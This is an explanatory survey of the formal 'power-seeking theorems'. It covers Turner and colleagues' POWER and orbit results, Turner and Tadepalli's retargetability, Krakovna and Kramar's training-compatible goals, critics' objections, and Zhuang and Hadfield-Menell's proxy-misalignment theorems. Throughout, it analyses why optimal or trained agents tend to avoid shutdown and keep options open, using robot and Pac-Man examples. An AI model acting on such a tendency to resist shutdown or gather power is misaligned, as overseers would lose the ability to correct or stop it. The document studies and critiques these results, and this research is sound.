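"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" subtracts R(s), the reward for the agent's current state, from the total discounted reward because the agent has no control over being there. It then multiplies the result by (1 − γ)/γ because the total would otherwise grow without limit as γ approaches 1. The discounted visits to later states add up to γ/(1 − γ), so the multiplication turns the total into an average reward per step.

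Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. One such number averages 0.5, and the highest of n such numbers averages n/(n + 1). At γ = 0.9, a robot that is off earns 10 × 0.5 = 5 on average, so its POWER is (5 − 0.5)/9 = 0.5. A robot in the hall earns an average of 0.5 there, then 0.75 per visit to the best of three rooms. Those visits, once discounted, add up to 9, so it earns 0.5 + 9 × 0.75 = 7.25 in total. Its POWER is (7.25 − 0.5)/9 = 0.75.

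On the doorstep, POWER depends on how much the robot values future rewards. With γ near 0, only the next state matters, so POWER is about 0.67, the average of the better of two random rewards. With γ near 1, the robot's final state matters most, and POWER rises to about 0.8, the average of the best of four.

One action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to a state with more POWER (strictly, with at least as much). Going into the hall therefore seeks more POWER than pressing the off switch. The definition compares two actions at a single moment. In *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an explainer of an earlier version, Turner imagines a clown who seeks POWER by stealing millions from organized crime, then gives it up by burning the money.

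Optimal agents also give up POWER, often deliberately. When the robot leaves the hall for a room, its POWER falls from 0.75 to 0.5. Turner compares such agents to consumers, who earn money to spend it.

An older measure called empowerment depends, in simple environments, on how many different states an agent could be in after a fixed number of steps. Turner and colleagues give an example in which empowerment differs depending on whether the number of steps is odd or even, whereas POWER converges as γ approaches 1. But POWER assumes that the agent follows the best policy, and some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, so by this measure almost anyone has the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this problem and define a variant for agents that don't know the best policy.

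### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

POWER depends heavily on which reward functions go into the average. If the only reward function in the average gives a point for being off and nothing for anything else, the off state has the highest POWER. In earlier versions, Turner and colleagues avoided this by assuming that the rewards of different states were independent random draws from the same distribution. Turner conceded in his explainer that nobody should expect this assumption to hold for a realistic task.

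The published theorems don't need that assumption, because they compare each reward function with its own rearrangements. A reward function in the house is a list of six numbers, one per state. Its orbit contains every list made by shuffling those numbers among the states. For example, if one state gives 1 point and the other five give 0, the orbit has six members, one for each state that could give the point.

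Turner and colleagues then define an inequality that holds for "most" reward functions. For any two quantities f₁ and f₂ that depend on the reward function, f₁ ≥most f₂ means that in every orbit:

number of members with f₁ > f₂ ≥ number of members with f₁ < f₂

Ties count for neither side, so f₁ is at least as large as f₂ for at least half of every orbit. (The formal definition also covers probability distributions over reward functions, shuffled in the same way.) This condition is weaker than the everyday "most", since an even split is enough. A tie throughout is also enough. If every state has the same reward, the orbit has only one member and every policy is optimal. But the inequality has to hold in every orbit, so no choice of the six numbers can produce one in which f₁ is smaller than f₂ for a majority of members.

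### The main results

The theorems require one set of options to contain a copy of another. The options at s contain a copy of the options at s′ if some way of swapping states in pairs turns every option at s′ that is uniquely best for some reward function into an option at s. For example, if an agent can stay in either of two neighbouring rooms, going back and forth between them is never better than staying in the better room, so going back and forth doesn't need a copy.

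If the options at s contain a copy of the options at s′, then at every discount rate:

POWER(s, γ) ≥most POWER(s′, γ)

A similar theorem covers actions. Suppose that at state s, the options that begin with action a contain a copy of those that begin with action a′, and that the agent can reach the states that follow these actions only by taking one of them (or an action with exactly the same effect). Then at every discount rate:

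P(a is optimal) ≥most P(a′ is optimal)

For a single reward function, P is 1 if some optimal policy takes the action and 0 otherwise. If the agent also can't return to s after taking a′, action a leads to more POWER for most reward functions. On AXRP, Turner gave the example of calling a friend before a day of shopping. You could ask whether the friend is free to drive you around, or you could say that you hate them and never want to see them again. After the insult, you can still do everything you could have done otherwise, except what requires a ride from the friend.

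An exact copy is harder to find than that example suggests. If the robot switches itself off, it stays off forever, but if it goes inside, it spends one step in the hall and the rest in a room. No swap of states turns one pattern into the other, so neither theorem applies to the choice on the doorstep or to the comparison between the hall and the off state. Both theorems would apply if the robot could also stay in the hall forever, because swapping "off" with "hall" would then turn staying off into staying in the hall.

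Turner and colleagues get much wider coverage by considering an agent that maximizes its average reward per step over an endless future, which corresponds to γ = 1. What such an agent passes through on the way makes no difference to its average. All that matters is the state in which it ends up, or the cycle of states that it ends up repeating. Suppose there are at least two states that the agent could reach and then stay in, and call one of them x. Then:

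P(ending up somewhere other than x is optimal) ≥most P(ending up in x is optimal)

If there are at least three such states, the opposite inequality does not hold, so some orbits lean strictly away from x.

Shutdown is a special case of x because it is a terminal state, which an agent can't leave. An agent that doesn't want to end up in an ordinary state, such as the middle of a room, may still pass through it, but an agent that doesn't want to end up shut down must never enter that state. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents that maximize average reward tend to avoid being shut down.

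However, the theorem applies equally to shutdown and any other terminal state. Most reward functions make it optimal for the robot to avoid shutdown because shutdown is only one of several final states, not because the robot has a particular attachment to staying on. They make it optimal to avoid the kitchen for the same reason, since the robot can't leave the kitchen either.

A more general theorem compares sets of final outcomes. Suppose two actions lead to sets that don't overlap, and one set contains a copy of the other. Then most reward functions favour the action that leads to the larger set, and that action also leads to more POWER for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues call this situation a fork in the road and think it is reasonably common where actions are irreversible.

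### The worked example and the proof

Suppose the robot maximizes average reward, and its four possible final states, the off state and three rooms, have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards, and the robot always goes to the state with the highest one. Each state gets the highest reward in 6 of these, so pressing the off switch is best in 6 cases. In the other 18, one of the rooms is best and the robot avoids shutdown.

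The doorstep and the hall also have rewards, but the robot spends only one step in each, so they don't affect its average. If all six rewards differ, the full orbit has 720 members, and shutdown is best under 180 of them, the same share as before.

Shuffling proves the theorem by pairing each assignment that favours shutdown with one that favours the kitchen. If the off state has the 4, exchanging its reward with the kitchen's gives another assignment in the same orbit, and this one makes the kitchen best. Two different assignments never turn into the same one, because repeating the exchange restores the original. Each assignment that favours shutdown therefore has its own partner, so assignments that favour shutdown can't be in the majority. The argument works in every orbit because it doesn't use the sizes of the rewards. Most of the formal proof consists of checking that the swap still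 turns optimal policies into optimal policies in more complicated environments.

The study and the bedroom give each assignment that favours shutdown two more partners, so assignments that avoid shutdown outnumber those that favour it by three to one. With k alternatives to shutdown, all with different rewards, the share of assignments that avoid it is k/(k + 1), which is 50% with one alternative, 90% with nine and 99% with 99. In a tic-tac-toe game from Turner's explainer, five moves end the game at once and a sixth leaves five possible final boards. A far-sighted player with random rewards has a 50% chance of preferring the sixth move and a 10% chance of preferring each of the others.

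The published theorem guarantees the tendency for only half of each orbit. Turner and colleagues left open whether having more ways to swap states always strengthens the tendency. Turner and Tadepalli's 2022 follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, proves a general version of the ratio and also covers procedures that aren't optimal.

The figure of 18 out of 24 is the share of possible assignments under which the robot avoids shutdown. It doesn't mean that a robot has a 75% chance of avoiding shutdown, because designers don't pick assignments at random. A designer who wants the robot to switch itself off when it has finished can give the off state the highest reward, which always produces one of the other six assignments. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some members of an orbit may be likelier than others, and that designers usually try to specify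 a good reward function. They reply that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking, which may be true but doesn't follow from the theorem.

Turner did try to address which reward functions are likely. He considered a process in which each extra bit of length halves a computer program's probability. If a program computes a reward function for which shutdown is best, adding a few lines that swap two states gives a slightly longer program for a reward function that avoids shutdown. If the swap adds 10 bits, the functions that avoid shutdown have at least about a thousandth of the combined probability of those that favour it. This guarantee is very weak, and Turner later corrected the argument to say that it becomes weaker as environments become more complex, because describing the swap takes more bits.

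He also pointed out that designers rarely assign rewards state by state. A rule such as "one point per clean tile" covers an enormous number of states, and most shuffles of its rewards couldn't practically be written down as a rule.

### How many final states are there?

The tendency depends on the number of alternatives, so the way a modeller divides the world into states can change the result. Suppose the modeller splits the off state into a million states, one for each combination of stopping position and battery charge. A robot that maximizes average reward then has a million off states and three rooms to choose from, and nearly every assignment of different rewards to them makes one of the off states best.

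Turner once accepted this objection but argues against it in *MDPs are not subjective*. He says the agent's implementation and the dynamics of its task determine the right MDP, so the modeller has no free choice. This reply is convincing for a video game, where the program fixes what counts as a separate state. It is harder to apply to a robot in a real house, because somebody has to decide which physical differences could affect its reward.

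In the video game Pac-Man, such details can change whether optimal players tend to stay alive. Turner and colleagues show that optimal players usually avoid being eaten by a ghost at the start, even though most reward functions look nothing like the game's usual score. They assume that the "game over" screen shows the final position of everything on the board, so a player who survives can reach thousands of different endings. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Turner for AXRP, asked what would happen if every game ended with the same blank screen. Turner answered that agents that maximize average reward would then not necessarily prefer staying alive to dying. Filan said this made them a bad model of how smart agents would behave. Turner agreed and suggested using a discount rate slightly below 1 instead, so that rewards collected before the end still count.

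### What Turner and colleagues did not prove

The theorems are about keeping options open and staying out of terminal states. Turner and colleagues conjecture that, when γ is close to 1, optimal policies also tend to gather resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". In an early version of the paper, they presented resource acquisition by far-sighted agents as the consequence of a theorem, but in later versions they call it a conjecture. They also say they don't yet understand formally whether, when or why policies that seek POWER disempower other agents.

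The conjecture would be difficult even to express in this framework. In a review of Turner's explainer, John Wentworth observed that an MDP of this kind treats the whole world as a single object with no parts, which makes it hard to say what a resource is, what an agent controls, or when two agents want the same thing. He suggested a model in which only a few nearby variables affect anything far away. In a long strategy game, for example, units and buildings come and go, but most of what a player can do depends on a few stocks of resources, and every player with distant goals will compete for them. Turner replied that Wentworth was right.

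An optimal policy does not always choose the action with more POWER. On AXRP, Turner imagined somebody who can teleport anywhere on Earth except one spot. Spending an extra step to upgrade the teleporter would increase their power slightly, but for almost every destination it is better to leave at once. Turner and colleagues give a small environment in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3, yet the action with more POWER has only a 1/3 chance of being optimal. POWER averages how well the agent could do across reward functions, so a large gain under a few of them can raise it even if the agent gains nothing under most.

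The other caveats concern the agent and its environment. Real agents seldom see everything relevant, and trained policies are seldom optimal. Irregular randomness in the environment can prevent the exact match the theorems require. Turner and colleagues state that they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power. Turner told AXRP in 2021 that the paper by itself shouldn't be "a significant update for real world AI risk", and he later became much more critical of its relevance.

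### The 2021 dispute over how to cite the theorem

In 2021 a critic posting as Ofer argued that nobody should cite the paper as formally proving a core argument about AI alignment. Ofer had spent more than 40 hours on the paper and was writing in an online forum where Turner had posted about it. The critic was almost certainly Ofer Givoli, whom Turner thanks in his explainer for feedback on an early version. Ofer counted about 19 non-trivial definitions and complained that the paper gives no simple description of the environments its main claim covers and no reason to think those environments matter. Ofer also thought the title could mislead, and that the theorems address only one of the instrumental values in the literature, self-preservation.

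To show how hard it is to tell where the claim applies, Givoli described a car on a one-way street with five parking spaces, the last of which represents shutdown. The car can stay in a space or drive on to the next, but can't reverse. If all the rewards differ, the first space has the highest reward in one-fifth of the possible assignments, so a far-sighted car drives on in the other four-fifths. With random rewards between 0 and 1 and γ close to 1, staying in the first space keeps POWER at about 5/6, while driving on reduces it to about 4/5. The optimal action therefore reduces POWER for most reward functions.

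Turner answered that the example supported his point, because most reward functions make the car end up in one of the first four spaces and not in the last. Both were right, since the car tends to avoid ending up in the shutdown space but doesn't tend to seek POWER at each step. When Givoli asked which condition the street violates, Turner explained that the actions have to lead to sets of outcomes that don't overlap. A car that stays where it is can still drive on later, so the sets do overlap. He agreed that the paper needed to explain this better.

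Givoli and Turner also argued about an example of a robot in a room with a vase. The version of the paper then available stated that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking the vase. Givoli objected that every reward function that favours an intact vase has a counterpart that favours a broken one, and that many others are indifferent. Turner replied that he had meant they tend to avoid breaking it *immediately*, since a robot with an intact vase can still break it later. The published paper includes the word "immediately".

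Givoli's other main counterexample, a version of Pac-Man in which at least one ghost always moves at random, is more damaging. Touching a ghost guarantees a particular final screen, but a player who survives can't guarantee any particular one, because the screen includes the ghosts' positions. Swapping states can only turn a guaranteed outcome into another guaranteed outcome, so the options after surviving contain no copy of the option of dying, and the theorem doesn't apply.

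Suppose surviving leads to screen A or screen B on the toss of a coin, dying leads to screen D, and two of the three screens have a reward of 1 while the other has 0. If D has the 0, surviving is better. If A or B has the 0, surviving is worth 0.5 and dying is worth 1. Dying is therefore optimal for two of the three assignments, even though survival leads to more possible endings. The player can't choose between A and B, so having both gives the player no more control.

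Turner answered this kind of objection by saying that the theorem should almost hold in an environment that almost has the right symmetry. He told AXRP that changing one transition probability by 0.0001 surely shouldn't invalidate the conclusion. That is plausible for tiny amounts of randomness, but he suspected it and had not proved it, and a coin toss involves much more randomness than that.

Turner and Givoli disagreed less about citing the paper than the tone of their exchange suggests. Turner strongly disputed almost everything in Givoli's comment, or thought it attacked claims he had never made, and he pointed to the caveats in the paper's conclusion. Givoli defended the advice not to cite the paper as proof of a core alignment argument, noting that an influential critic of AI risk arguments seemed to have taken an earlier version to formalize instrumental convergence. Turner replied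 that he still agreed with the advice, but that the warning had been useful for the very different version of a year earlier and was no longer needed. Ngo and colleagues nevertheless later credited the paper with formalizing instrumental convergence, although it has no theorem about resources, better technology or cognitive enhancement, which are also on Bostrom's list.

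## Extensions to imperfect and trained agents

Engineers rarely produce optimal policies outside small environments, so theorems about optimal policies have limited bearing on the systems they build. In 2022 Turner and the computer scientist Prasad Tadepalli showed that the argument does not depend on optimality. The proof that the robot in the house tends to avoid shutdown requires only that swapping two rewards changes what the robot does. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* turns this observation into a theorem that also covers careless agents, easily satisfied agents and agents that aim for the worst outcome. A year later, two DeepMind researchers applied the theorem to agents that acquire their goals in training.

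### Retargetability

Suppose Pac-Man can go left, where a ghost will kill him, or right, where he can end the game with either a cherry or an apple. Let A be the set containing only death, and B the set containing the cherry and the apple. A decision procedure takes some parameter θ, such as a list of utilities for the three outcomes. It ends in A with probability p(A | θ) and in B with probability p(B | θ). It favours the set with the higher probability.

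The procedure is n-fold retargetable from A to B if, for every θ, there are n ways of shuffling the entries that meet the following conditions whenever they act on a member of θ's orbit that favours A:

1. Each of the n shuffles produces a parameter that favours B.
2. Each shuffle produces a parameter that is among those under consideration.
3. Two different shuffles never produce the same parameter, even if they start from different members of the orbit.

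The theorem states that if a procedure is n-fold retargetable from A to B, then in every orbit:

number of members that favour B ≥ n × number of members that favour A

The proof counts parameters as it does for optimal policies, except that each parameter that favours A now has n partners that favour B. Pac-Man's procedure is usually twofold retargetable, because the utility of death can be swapped with that of either the cherry or the apple. At least two-thirds of the members that favour either set then favour survival.

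This proof does not require the agent to choose well, or θ to represent a goal. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of a procedure that reads a number from 1 to 6, sends Pac-Man to the ghost if the number is 1, and otherwise keeps him alive. This procedure is fivefold retargetable. A "stubborn" procedure that sends him to the ghost regardless of its parameter is not retargetable.

### An agent that makes mistakes

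A common model of an imperfect agent is the Boltzmann chooser, which picks each outcome with a probability proportional to e^(utility/T). A higher temperature T makes its choices more random. If three outcomes have utilities 10, 5 and 0 and T is 5, their weights are e² ≈ 7.39, e¹ ≈ 2.72 and e⁰ = 1. The agent therefore picks the best outcome 67% of the time, the middle one 24% and the worst one 9%.

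There are six ways to assign the three utilities, and death has each utility in two of them. The table gives the probability that Pac-Man dies under four procedures. The satisficer picks at random among the outcomes whose utility is at least 3.

| Utility of death | Picks the best | Boltzmann, T = 5 | Satisficer | Picks the worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 67% | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 0% | 24% | 50% | 0% |
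| 0 | 0% | 9% | 0% | 100% |

The Boltzmann chooser favours death in two of the six assignments and survival in the other four, exactly like the agent that always picks the best outcome. The agent that picks the worst outcome also survives in four of the six. The satisficer never favours death, but it favours survival in only two assignments and ties in the rest. (A caption in the paper gives two-thirds as the share that strictly favours survival for all four procedures, which is wrong for the satisficer. The theorem still holds, since it ignores ties.)

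Every column averages 33%, the same as the chance that Pac-Man dies if he picks an outcome at random. Less reliable choices can even strengthen the tendency. At T = 20 the agent picks the best outcome only 42% of the time, so survival is more likely than death under all six assignments. By the paper's definition, a trained policy seeks power when its actions lead to states with high POWER. An agent can therefore "seek power" without wanting it, because more of the available outcomes are reachable from those states.

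Turner and Tadepalli also prove the result for agents that sample a few options at random and take the best of them, and for quantilizers, which choose at random from, say, the top 10% of options. More generally, the result covers any procedure whose choice probabilities depend only on the options' expected utilities, provided that B contains n copies of A and that the swaps leave the full set of options unchanged. It therefore doesn't cover agents that favor an option out of habit. For example, if Pac-Man goes left unless the fruit is worth at least 20 more than death, reordering the values 10, 5 and 0 never changes his choice.

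A reader also pointed out, in a comment on Turner's post about the paper, that "most settings favour" doesn't always rank options consistently. Suppose an agent chooses among X, Y and Z, and its parameter has three possible settings. It picks X, Y and Z with probabilities 1/6, 3/6 and 2/6 under the first setting, 2/6, 1/6 and 3/6 under the second, and 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6 under the third. X is then likelier than Y under two of the three settings, Y is likelier than Z under two, and Z is likelier than X under two. Turner called the comment a nice contribution. The reader later noted that the problem disappears when the procedure can only return yes or no, as in the results about optimality.

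### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli also discussed learned policies, using the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* as their example. The player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The game is hard for learning algorithms because rewards are rare.

Turner and Tadepalli begin with the first move, which can be up, down, left, right or jump. A simple learner tries moves for 100 rounds, usually repeating the best one it has found and occasionally exploring, and then settles on the move that seems best. If it explores 10% of the time, their formula gives it at least a 92% chance of settling on the best move. They prove that this learner is fourfold retargetable away from "down", meaning that at least four times as many reward settings favour the other moves as favour "down".

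But if the player will die unless the first move is down, the learner, which is rewarded for the move itself, tends to die. An agent whose reward depends on where it ends up tends to go down and survive, because most final outcomes require it to be alive. The same theorem gives opposite predictions depending on what the parameter controls. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that agents retargetable only over actions seem less worrying, but add that such agents are also less useful.

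The main analysis is about whether agents leave the first room. It assumes the agent's reward depends only on the screen at step 1,000 and the game has no randomness. If a reward function can assign any number to any screen, a maximizer tends to leave, because many more final screens can be reached by leaving than by staying. The strength of the tendency is the ratio of the two numbers. If 1,000 final screens were possible without leaving and another 50,000 only after leaving, at least 50 times as many reward functions would favour leaving as staying. Turner and Tadepalli don't calculate the real numbers, but leaving almost certainly makes far more screens possible.

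Nobody would write a separate reward for every screen, so the analysis also covers rewards that attach a fixed value to each kind of item. A player who stays in the first room can finish with the key or with nothing, while one who leaves can finish with a sword, a torch or an amulet instead. Swapping the key's value with each other item's value gives a ratio of at least three to one in favour of leaving.

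These results describe an agent that already knows how to get whatever it values. The analysis of actual learning algorithms is much less formal. Turner and Tadepalli infer from published scores that DQN, an algorithm from 2015, never reaches the key. It would therefore behave the same way whatever the items were worth, so changing their values could not retarget it. They expect Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, to be highly retargetable, but they did not train either algorithm on shuffled rewards to check.

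They also exclude the reward function that is zero everywhere, because shuffling its values leaves it unchanged and an agent trained on it would stay in the room. They attribute this to inductive bias, the tendency of training to find some solutions rather than others.

They conclude from this that better training methods will be more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced ones will tend to produce agents that seek power in the real world. The argument that useful methods must be able to train agents for many tasks is plausible. They label as speculation the further step that different reward settings would give an advanced agent different internal goals.

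### Goals that fit the training

Designers choose rewards carefully and train the agent on them, so a count over all possible reward functions seems to ignore the purpose of training. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) count only the goals that training has not ruled out. They argue that power-seeking may be likely to arise in trained agents, and that we can use it to predict what such agents will do in new situations.

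"Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents" assumes that the agent learns a goal, represented as a reward function that may differ from the one used in training. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the agent took the best available action in each state it visited during training. In the video game CoinRun, for example, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that always lay at the end of the level, so both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit the training. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

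Krakovna and Kramar then place the agent in a new state where one action is certain to shut it down. Rewards in states the agent never visited during training don't affect how well a goal fits that training, so shuffling them produces another training-compatible goal. The agent can receive the reward for shutdown only once, but it can receive the reward for a recurrent state, one it can keep returning to with certainty, many times.

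Suppose shutdown is the best choice under some goal. It must then have a higher reward than any recurrent state that the agent could visit more than once, counting later visits at a discount. If we exchange the rewards of shutdown and one such recurrent state, the agent can collect the higher reward repeatedly by staying on, so shutdown is no longer best. If there are n recurrent states of this kind, the procedure is n-fold retargetable, and

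share of training-compatible goals that favour avoiding shutdown ≥ n/(n + 1)

The result rests on the following assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal, and training is equally likely to give it any goal in the training-compatible set.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative.
- The agent cares enough about the future. At γ = 0.9, a state where it could stay forever counts towards n if it is at most 22 steps away.
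- The shutdown state is new, and the agent can't reach any state from its training.

Suppose engineers train the robot in an office, then put it in the hall of a house it has never seen, with an off switch and three rooms whose doors lock behind it. With γ at 0.9, staying in a room forever is worth 10 times as much as shutdown if the two states have equal rewards. If the four possible final states have rewards of 100, 3, 2 and 1 in some order, the robot switches itself off only when shutdown has the reward of 100. That happens in 6 of the 24 assignments, so three-quarters of them favour avoiding shutdown, which exactly matches the bound for n = 3.

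The share is often much higher. If the rewards are 4, 3, 2 and 1, the robot never switches itself off, because even a shutdown reward of 4 is less than the total of 30 that a room is worth. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, shutdown is best in only one case in 4,000. In Turner and colleagues' version, where the robot keeps collecting the reward for being off, shutdown would be best in one case in four. Most of this difference comes from Krakovna and Kramar's decision to give the shutdown reward only once, which has nothing to do with training.

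The ban on negative rewards matters just as much. Subtracting 5 from each of the rewards 4, 3, 2 and 1 turns them into −1, −2, −3 and −4. Staying on then yields a total of −10 or less, while shutdown yields −4 or more, so the robot switches itself off under all 24 assignments. Designers sometimes give an agent a negative reward for every step to make it finish sooner, so an agent could plausibly learn such a goal.

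The theorem can shuffle rewards among states because it assumes the agent faces entirely new ones. If the engineers had switched the robot off a thousand times in the office and rewarded it every time, the theorem would still treat its reward for being off in the house as unconstrained. A real learner would probably apply some of what it learned in the office to the house. Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions and ask others to relax them and to investigate how likely they are to hold.

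### An argument about populations of agents

Jannes Elstner wrote *What are the power-seeking theorems?* for a question-and-answer site. The article was finished in July 2023, and markov (2023) announced it that August in *Stampy's AI Safety Info*. A reader posting as CarolusRenniusVitellius objected that the article defined power wrongly and that the theorems are about processes that produce agents, not about any particular agent.

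Elstner was right about the definition. The article's definition is essentially POWER, but the critic had described power as roughly the number of states an agent can reach.

The critic's other point was stronger. It used the example of a game lasting up to a million steps, in which the agent can quit at any step and each possible reward function gives a point for quitting at one particular step. At step 436, more than 99.9% of these reward functions favour carrying on, but a designer can simply reward the agent for quitting then, as with the robot's off switch. The critic added that a few extra atoms vastly increase the number of states a room can be in, yet nobody expects an agent to prefer the room with more atoms for that reason.

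Elstner accepted this as a criticism of Turner's work, but replied that Krakovna and Kramar do not pick reward functions at random from all possible ones. The critic agreed that their result applies more directly to particular agents, and that a random draw is a more reasonable model of how an agent behaves in new situations than of how designers choose rewards.

The critic doubted that the theorem would still hold if the agent's goal were a neural network of fixed size, which can't assign a separate reward to every state. Elstner thought it would, as long as there are some inputs that the network never saw in training, which is nearly always true of images. The critic found this plausible. However, the network must also be able to represent the goal with the two rewards exchanged, and changing its output for one image will usually change its output for similar ones.

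The critic also argued that the result depends on the ratio of recurrent to terminal states, and that a thousand times as many terminal states would make the agent a thousand times less retargetable. This is correct for the guarantee if the agent can choose among those terminal states. If there are 12 ways of shutting down and three rooms, and each reward is more than ten times the next, the highest reward belongs to a form of shutdown in 12 cases out of 15, so only 20% of assignments favour staying on. With random rewards between 0 and 1, though, the robot would still stay on more than 99.9% of the time, because it can collect a room's reward repeatedly. Terminal states the agent can't reach wouldn't weaken the result, although the critic suspected they would, because their rewards don't affect what the agent does.

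The last objection was that any nontrivial inductive bias breaks the theorem, because the proof counts goals without weighting them by how likely training is to produce them. In the example with rewards of 100, 3, 2 and 1, 18 assignments favour staying on and 6 favour shutdown. If training were twice as likely to produce each of those 6, only 40% of agents would shut down. At ten times as likely, 77% would. "Any nontrivial bias" is therefore too strong, since a bias towards shutdown has to exceed a factor of three here to reverse the majority. But nobody has shown that real biases are smaller than that, and they could also favour staying on. The critic suggested rebuilding the argument around a probability distribution over ways of generalizing, but noted that this distribution would itself be the inductive bias. Elstner didn't answer this in the thread, and the critic offered to add a caveat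 to the article.

### From optimal to trained

Turner and Tadepalli removed the requirement that agents choose optimally, but they proved retargetability for only one learning algorithm, the simple one that picks a first move. Krakovna and Kramar took account of training but assumed optimality again, since their agent acts optimally for its learned goal both in training and afterwards. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes their result as moving the idealization from optimality to compatibility with training "rather than discharging it". Tarsney makes a related point about the whole family of theorems, arguing that results that depend on substantial assumptions about an agent's final goals can give only limited support to instrumental convergence as Bostrom meant it.

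The argument still depends mostly on the assumption that a goal and its shuffled versions are about equally likely. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem doesn't require this assumption, but turning its count into a probability does. Krakovna and Kramar make the assumption for every goal that fits the training. If training makes some of those goals much more likely than others, the agent might still let its owner switch it off even if 99% of them favour avoiding shutdown.

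## The theorem that an incomplete proxy ruins what it leaves out

The power-seeking theorems count reward functions without regard to how close each one comes to what the designers want. Another group of theorems describes what happens when a capable system pursues a goal that is only partly right. They formalize a remark from Stuart Russell's *Of myths and moonshine*, which appeared on Edge.org in November 2014. Russell (2014) wrote that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it controls will often "set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that people may care about one of those variables. He compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

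Economists know a close relative of this problem as Goodhart's law, after a 1975 paper by Charles Goodhart. The law is that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. Neither Russell's remark nor Goodhart's law specifies when the trouble starts or how bad it gets. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), which NeurIPS accepted in 2020, answers both questions for a simple model.

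### The model and its first theorem

In the model, a state of the world is a list of amounts, one for each of L attributes. The robot's owner has a continuous utility function U that increases with every attribute. The owner can't list everything that matters, so the robot gets a proxy utility function that depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L. The proxy also increases with each attribute it includes.

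Two things limit what the robot can do. Each attribute has a lower bound, and a state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the constraint function C is continuous and rises with every attribute. Reducing any attribute therefore leaves room to increase another. The robot moves the world along a continuous path of feasible states and brings the proxy arbitrarily close to its highest possible value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about how the robot does this.

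Their first theorem is that if the path settles at a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out is at its lower bound there. If one were above its bound, the robot could reduce it slightly without affecting the proxy, and use what this frees to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. The proxy would then rise, so the path would not have settled there.

In the simplest case, two attributes a and b share 10 units of a resource, neither can fall below zero, and the proxy counts only a. The robot starts at (5, 5), can raise a only by taking from b, and ends at (10, 0). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the theorem unsurprising and add that the final state need not be bad.

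Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, so utility is the sum of the four amounts. The squares of those amounts can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose the system starts with 1 unit of each of these and 7 units of each of the other two, for a utility of 16. As it shifts resources towards the proxy, it can pass through 5 units of all four, where utility peaks at 20. It ends with about 7.07 units each of revenue and engagement quality and none of the other two, which lowers utility to 14.1.

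### When utility falls without limit

The second theorem concerns how far utility can fall. Its condition is that for every number u, the states that satisfy C(s) ≤ 0 and give the owner a utility of at least u form a compact set, which here means one that includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Roughly, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction will eventually reach a state that is either impossible or has a utility below u.

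The condition holds if and only if the following is true for every u, every proxy that omits at least one attribute, and every attribute it omits: there is some number B such that, if the attribute's lower bound is below B, optimizing the proxy eventually takes utility down to u or less. (If the robot only keeps returning to near-perfect proxy values without staying there, utility keeps returning to that level too.)

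To see why, suppose the owner of a and b has the utility function ln(a) + ln(b), and take u = 2. Among the feasible states with a utility of at least 2, the highest value of a is about 9.2. The robot maximizes a, so it will take more from b to push a above 9.2, and from then on utility is below 2. The same argument works for any other u, however low, as long as b can get close enough to zero.

The result depends heavily on the utility function. The table shows four of them as the robot moves resources from b to a.

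| Owner's utility | (5, 5) | (9, 1) | (9.99, 0.01) | b approaches 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln(a) + ln(b) | 3.22 | 2.20 | −2.30 | falls without limit |
| √a + √b | 4.47 | 4.00 | 3.26 | 3.16 |
| a + b | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| a × b | 25 | 9 | 0.1 | 0 |

The robot does the same thing in every row, but the owner's loss differs. The loss is unlimited if the owner's utility is a sum of logarithms, and at most 29% if it is a sum of square roots. An owner who cares only about the sum of a and b loses nothing, because each unit is worth as much to them in a as in b.

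Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition that is easier to check. They define the sensitivity of an attribute as the utility gained by spending a little more of the resource on it. With logarithms, the sensitivity of a is 1/a, so it is 0.2 when a is 5 and 0.1 when a is 10. Utility falls without limit if the lower bounds are again low enough and three other conditions hold: utility and cost are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, an extra unit of any attribute always costs at least some fixed amount, and each attribute's sensitivity shrinks towards zero, without ever rising, as the attribute grows. Square roots also have diminishing returns, but with them the owner's loss is limited because b can't fall below zero.

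The recommendation example doesn't fit the theorem, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present it as meeting the conditions. The theorem requires a constraint function that rises with every attribute everywhere. The example's constraint squares diversity, and the square of a negative number is positive, so pushing diversity below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them. Utility therefore stops falling at 14.1, however low they set the lower bounds.

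### Do the assumptions contain the catastrophe?

In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), the first of four reviewers complained that the assumptions about strictly increasing functions were "doing a lot of work" that a casual reader might miss. In this reviewer's paraphrase of the second theorem, moving arbitrarily far lowers utility arbitrarily unless one can move arbitrarily far without lowering it arbitrarily. The second reviewer found it obvious that a user could lose a lot if the objective includes only some of what they value.

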